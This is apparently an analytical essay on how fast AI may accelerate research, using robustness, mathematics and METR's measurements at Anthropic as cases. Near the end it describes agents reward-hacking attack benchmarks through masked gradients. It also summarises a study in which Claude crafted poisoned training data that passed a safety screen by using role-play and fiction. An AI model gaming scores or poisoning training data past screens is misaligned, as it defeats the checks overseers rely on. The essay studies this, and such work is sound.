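Faster research does reveal a dead end sooner. Suppose a problem has a 65% chance of having a solution and, if it has one, researchers have a 5% chance of finding it each year. After forty years of failed work, the chance that a solution exists falls to about 20%. Researchers working ten times as fast would reach the same estimate in four years.

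Faster research also helps little when the goal is badly defined. A company can develop ten times as many ways to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests, but if people disagree about which requests are harmful, they will also disagree about whether any of the methods has solved the problem.

The third obstacle is waiting for experiments. Suppose a project takes a year, half of it spent thinking and writing code and half waiting for training runs to finish. If AI does the first half ten times as fast, the project still takes 6.6 months, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

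Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a less strict model, in which extra work by researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If $L$ is the factor by which research labour grows and $C$ the factor by which computing power for experiments grows, then

$$s = \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With the same computing power, nine times as much labour makes research three times as fast. Research speed has no fixed limit in this model, but each doubling takes four times as much labour.

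The computation and time that experiments need vary a lot between problems. Training the record CIFAR-10 network took far less computation than training even a small language model, so a laboratory could run many robustness experiments at once. Finding out whether a large model behaves well only during tests may require training several large models. Experiments on methods that depend on human ratings also can't finish until people provide the ratings.

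### Mathematics in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The most useful figure for a forecaster is the number of problems OpenAI gave the model, about 4,000 (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Companies usually announce successes without saying how many problems they tried, so forecasters can't work out a success rate.

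The model made progress on 372 problems, or 9.3% of those it tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems it tried. The paper's very rough estimate of the cost is $100 to $1,000 per result.

For comparison, the conjectures on the list that Bergal described had a half-life of 117 years, which means that mathematicians resolved about 0.6% of the open ones each year. At that rate, solving 5.9% would take about ten years.

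This comparison is loose, since OpenAI's 4,000 problems were not a sample from the same list. The 5.9% is also a one-off jump, not a new yearly rate. The model has already solved the problems within its reach, and the remaining ones are harder on average, so a second attempt by the same model would probably solve fewer. Future progress depends on how quickly better models arrive and how much more computation companies are willing to spend.

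In a smaller test in February 2026, OpenAI probably solved at least five of ten unpublished research problems that eleven mathematicians had taken from their own work, as Harvey (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The success rates of 50% and 9.3% come from different models and very different problems, which shows how much such a rate depends on who chooses the problems.

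AI also helped solve some famous problems. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's October release ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been, and an AI-assisted proof of the whole hypothesis followed in November. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that some quantities with short definitions take an enormous amount of arithmetic to compute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described the release of these VP ≠ VNP proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

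At the end of 2025, the time-based version of Laplace's rule would have given the Riemann hypothesis about a 0.6% chance of being resolved within a year, and VP ≠ VNP about a 2% chance. But anyone who picks these two examples now knows how they turned out, and with thousands of open problems, a few unlikely ones will be resolved in any year. The 4,000 problems are better evidence because that count includes the failures.

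### How much faster is AI research?

The most direct measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures, which compare recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

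| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it. It also found that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

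A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic may instead have benefited from the same training method as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models show one similar change, in late 2025. If the comment is right, a forecaster could learn little from the doubling about how much AI can help with research on other problems. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

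The result surprised some specialists. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Forecasters had again underestimated progress in capabilities, as they did on MATH and MMLU.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, calculates how much AI must be helping individual researchers if METR is right:

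1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training computation. For overall progress to double, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Under the square-root formula, they need four to nine times as much labour to improve algorithms at that rate.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's estimate for today is about ten times.

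Anthropic's staff informally put the effect at about twelve times. By Cotra's estimate, a tenfold gain in labour only doubles overall progress. She stresses that her figure is very uncertain, but the calculation shows why a forecaster shouldn't use an employee's sense of being ten times faster as $s$.

If better models speed up research, the speedup will grow over time. Suppose research runs at the old speed this year and its speed doubles each year after that. The next five years would then contain 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 years of work at the old speed, and the time-based formula would give robustness a 72% chance of being solved. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. If that happened, five-year base rates from human research would be of little use.

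OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures something different: how often its coding agents finish a research task without human help. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), gives these estimates:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
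| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | – | 25% |

Agents' uneven success across tasks limits how much they speed up a whole project. Suppose a project is half monitoring and half this kind of coding, and every task an agent finishes saves all the human time it would have taken. People still have to do 21% of the monitoring and 75% of the coding, or 48% of the total, so the project goes about twice as fast. Raising the agents' success rate on monitoring to 100% would make it only 2.7 times as fast, while raising their success rate on coding to 79% would make it 4.8 times as fast. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

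Both sets of figures concern research that makes models more capable. Alignment researchers at these companies can use the same tools, but how much they gain depends on how much computing power they get. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through. A forecaster therefore can't assume that alignment research has also doubled in speed.

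### Which results can a machine check?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's evidence fits that concern, since much of it involves tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. OpenAI's figures fit it less well, because agents did worst on work where programmers can usually test whether the code runs. Being able to check results may be necessary but not sufficient for fast automated progress.

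Robustness research involves both kinds of task:

| Task | What would confirm success? | What would confirm failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a conjecture | A proof that a checking program accepts | A counterexample |
| Raise certified accuracy | Valid certificates for more test images | An adversarial example for a certified image |
| Break a defence | Altered images within the limit that get wrong labels | Nothing short of a proof: the attack may have been too weak |
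| Build a defence without a proof | Nothing: nobody has broken it yet | Altered images within the limit that get wrong labels |
| Find a fault that researchers planted in a model | The planted fault | A wrong answer |
| Oversee work that people can't check | Nothing direct | An error that somebody happens to notice |

Certified accuracy is the part of robustness most like mathematics. An AI agent could propose thousands of network designs, train each one and keep those with the most certificates. It would need a formally verified certifier, like the one Tobler and colleagues wrote, because an agent rewarded for certificates might exploit any bug in an unverified one.

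A proof also has to prove the right thing. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI's October result on the Riemann hypothesis can be stated formally in nine lines using a standard definition, so people can easily understand the statement. The statement behind a robustness certificate is also short, namely that no allowed change to this image alters the label. For most alignment problems, nobody can write the statement. A proof checker can't verify that a chatbot never deceives its users until someone defines deception precisely enough.

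For defences without a proof, faster research moves the bottleneck to testing. Suppose AI agents propose 10,000 defences, 10 of which work, and AutoAttack catches 98% of the rest. It misses about 200, so about 210 appear to work. Few people are able to judge these, and if an expert like Carlini needs two days for each, checking them all takes about 420 working days. If human researchers proposed only 100 defences, about two would need checking, which would take four days.

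Selection makes this worse. An agent rewarded for its AutoAttack score will keep whatever raises the score, including masked gradients. This is reward hacking, with the benchmark as the reward model. MeanSparse's two points of false improvement came from one team trying to build a better defence, and thousands of agents optimising the same score would find many more false improvements.

OpenAI's mathematical release also drew complaints that it put results before understanding. A proof is valid even if nobody finds it enlightening. But experts test a defence by first working out why existing attacks fail, so a defence that nobody understands would be harder to trust.

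### Automating the attacks

Testing would stop being the bottleneck if AI could do it. In the example above, suppose an automated attacker designs a new attack for each of the 210 surviving defences and breaks 95% of the 200 that don't work. About 10 of those would remain, along with the 10 that do work. An expert could check all 20 in 40 days and would find that half of them work.

Attacking is also easier to automate than defending. An agent that alters an image can check within a fraction of a second whether the classifier gets it wrong, so it can make many attempts with reliable feedback. AI should therefore help researchers break defences faster before it helps them build good ones faster.

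In an early example from 2023, Carlini broke AI-Guardian with attack code that GPT-4 wrote to his instructions, though he designed the attack himself. AutoAdvExBench, a collection of published defences that he, Rando and others assembled in 2025, tests whether an agent can design and code an attack without human help. The agent receives a defence's code and has to produce images that fool the defence, and a program scores the result. In the original tests, agents broke most of the defences that had been simplified into exercises, but only a small share of those in researchers' own, often messy code. Those agents date from early 2025, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026 alone, so the original scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

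Automated attacks are already a normal part of work on language models. The UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI, for example, have used them to search for universal jailbreaks. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of attack. They told Claude to write training data that would make a small model misaligned while still passing a safety screen, and let it practise against the screen. After enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. This shows that an AI system can find weaknesses in an alignment method when it gets a clear score for each attempt, but not that the same system could build a screen that withstands such attacks.

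No AI agent has yet raised the CIFAR-10 robustness record. That is weak evidence about what agents can do, since no company has announced an effort on robustness comparable to OpenAI's run through 4,000 mathematical problems. Such a run would be fairly cheap for certified accuracy, where each design gets a reliable score. For ordinary robust accuracy, the organisers would first need an automated attacker they trust more than AutoAttack.
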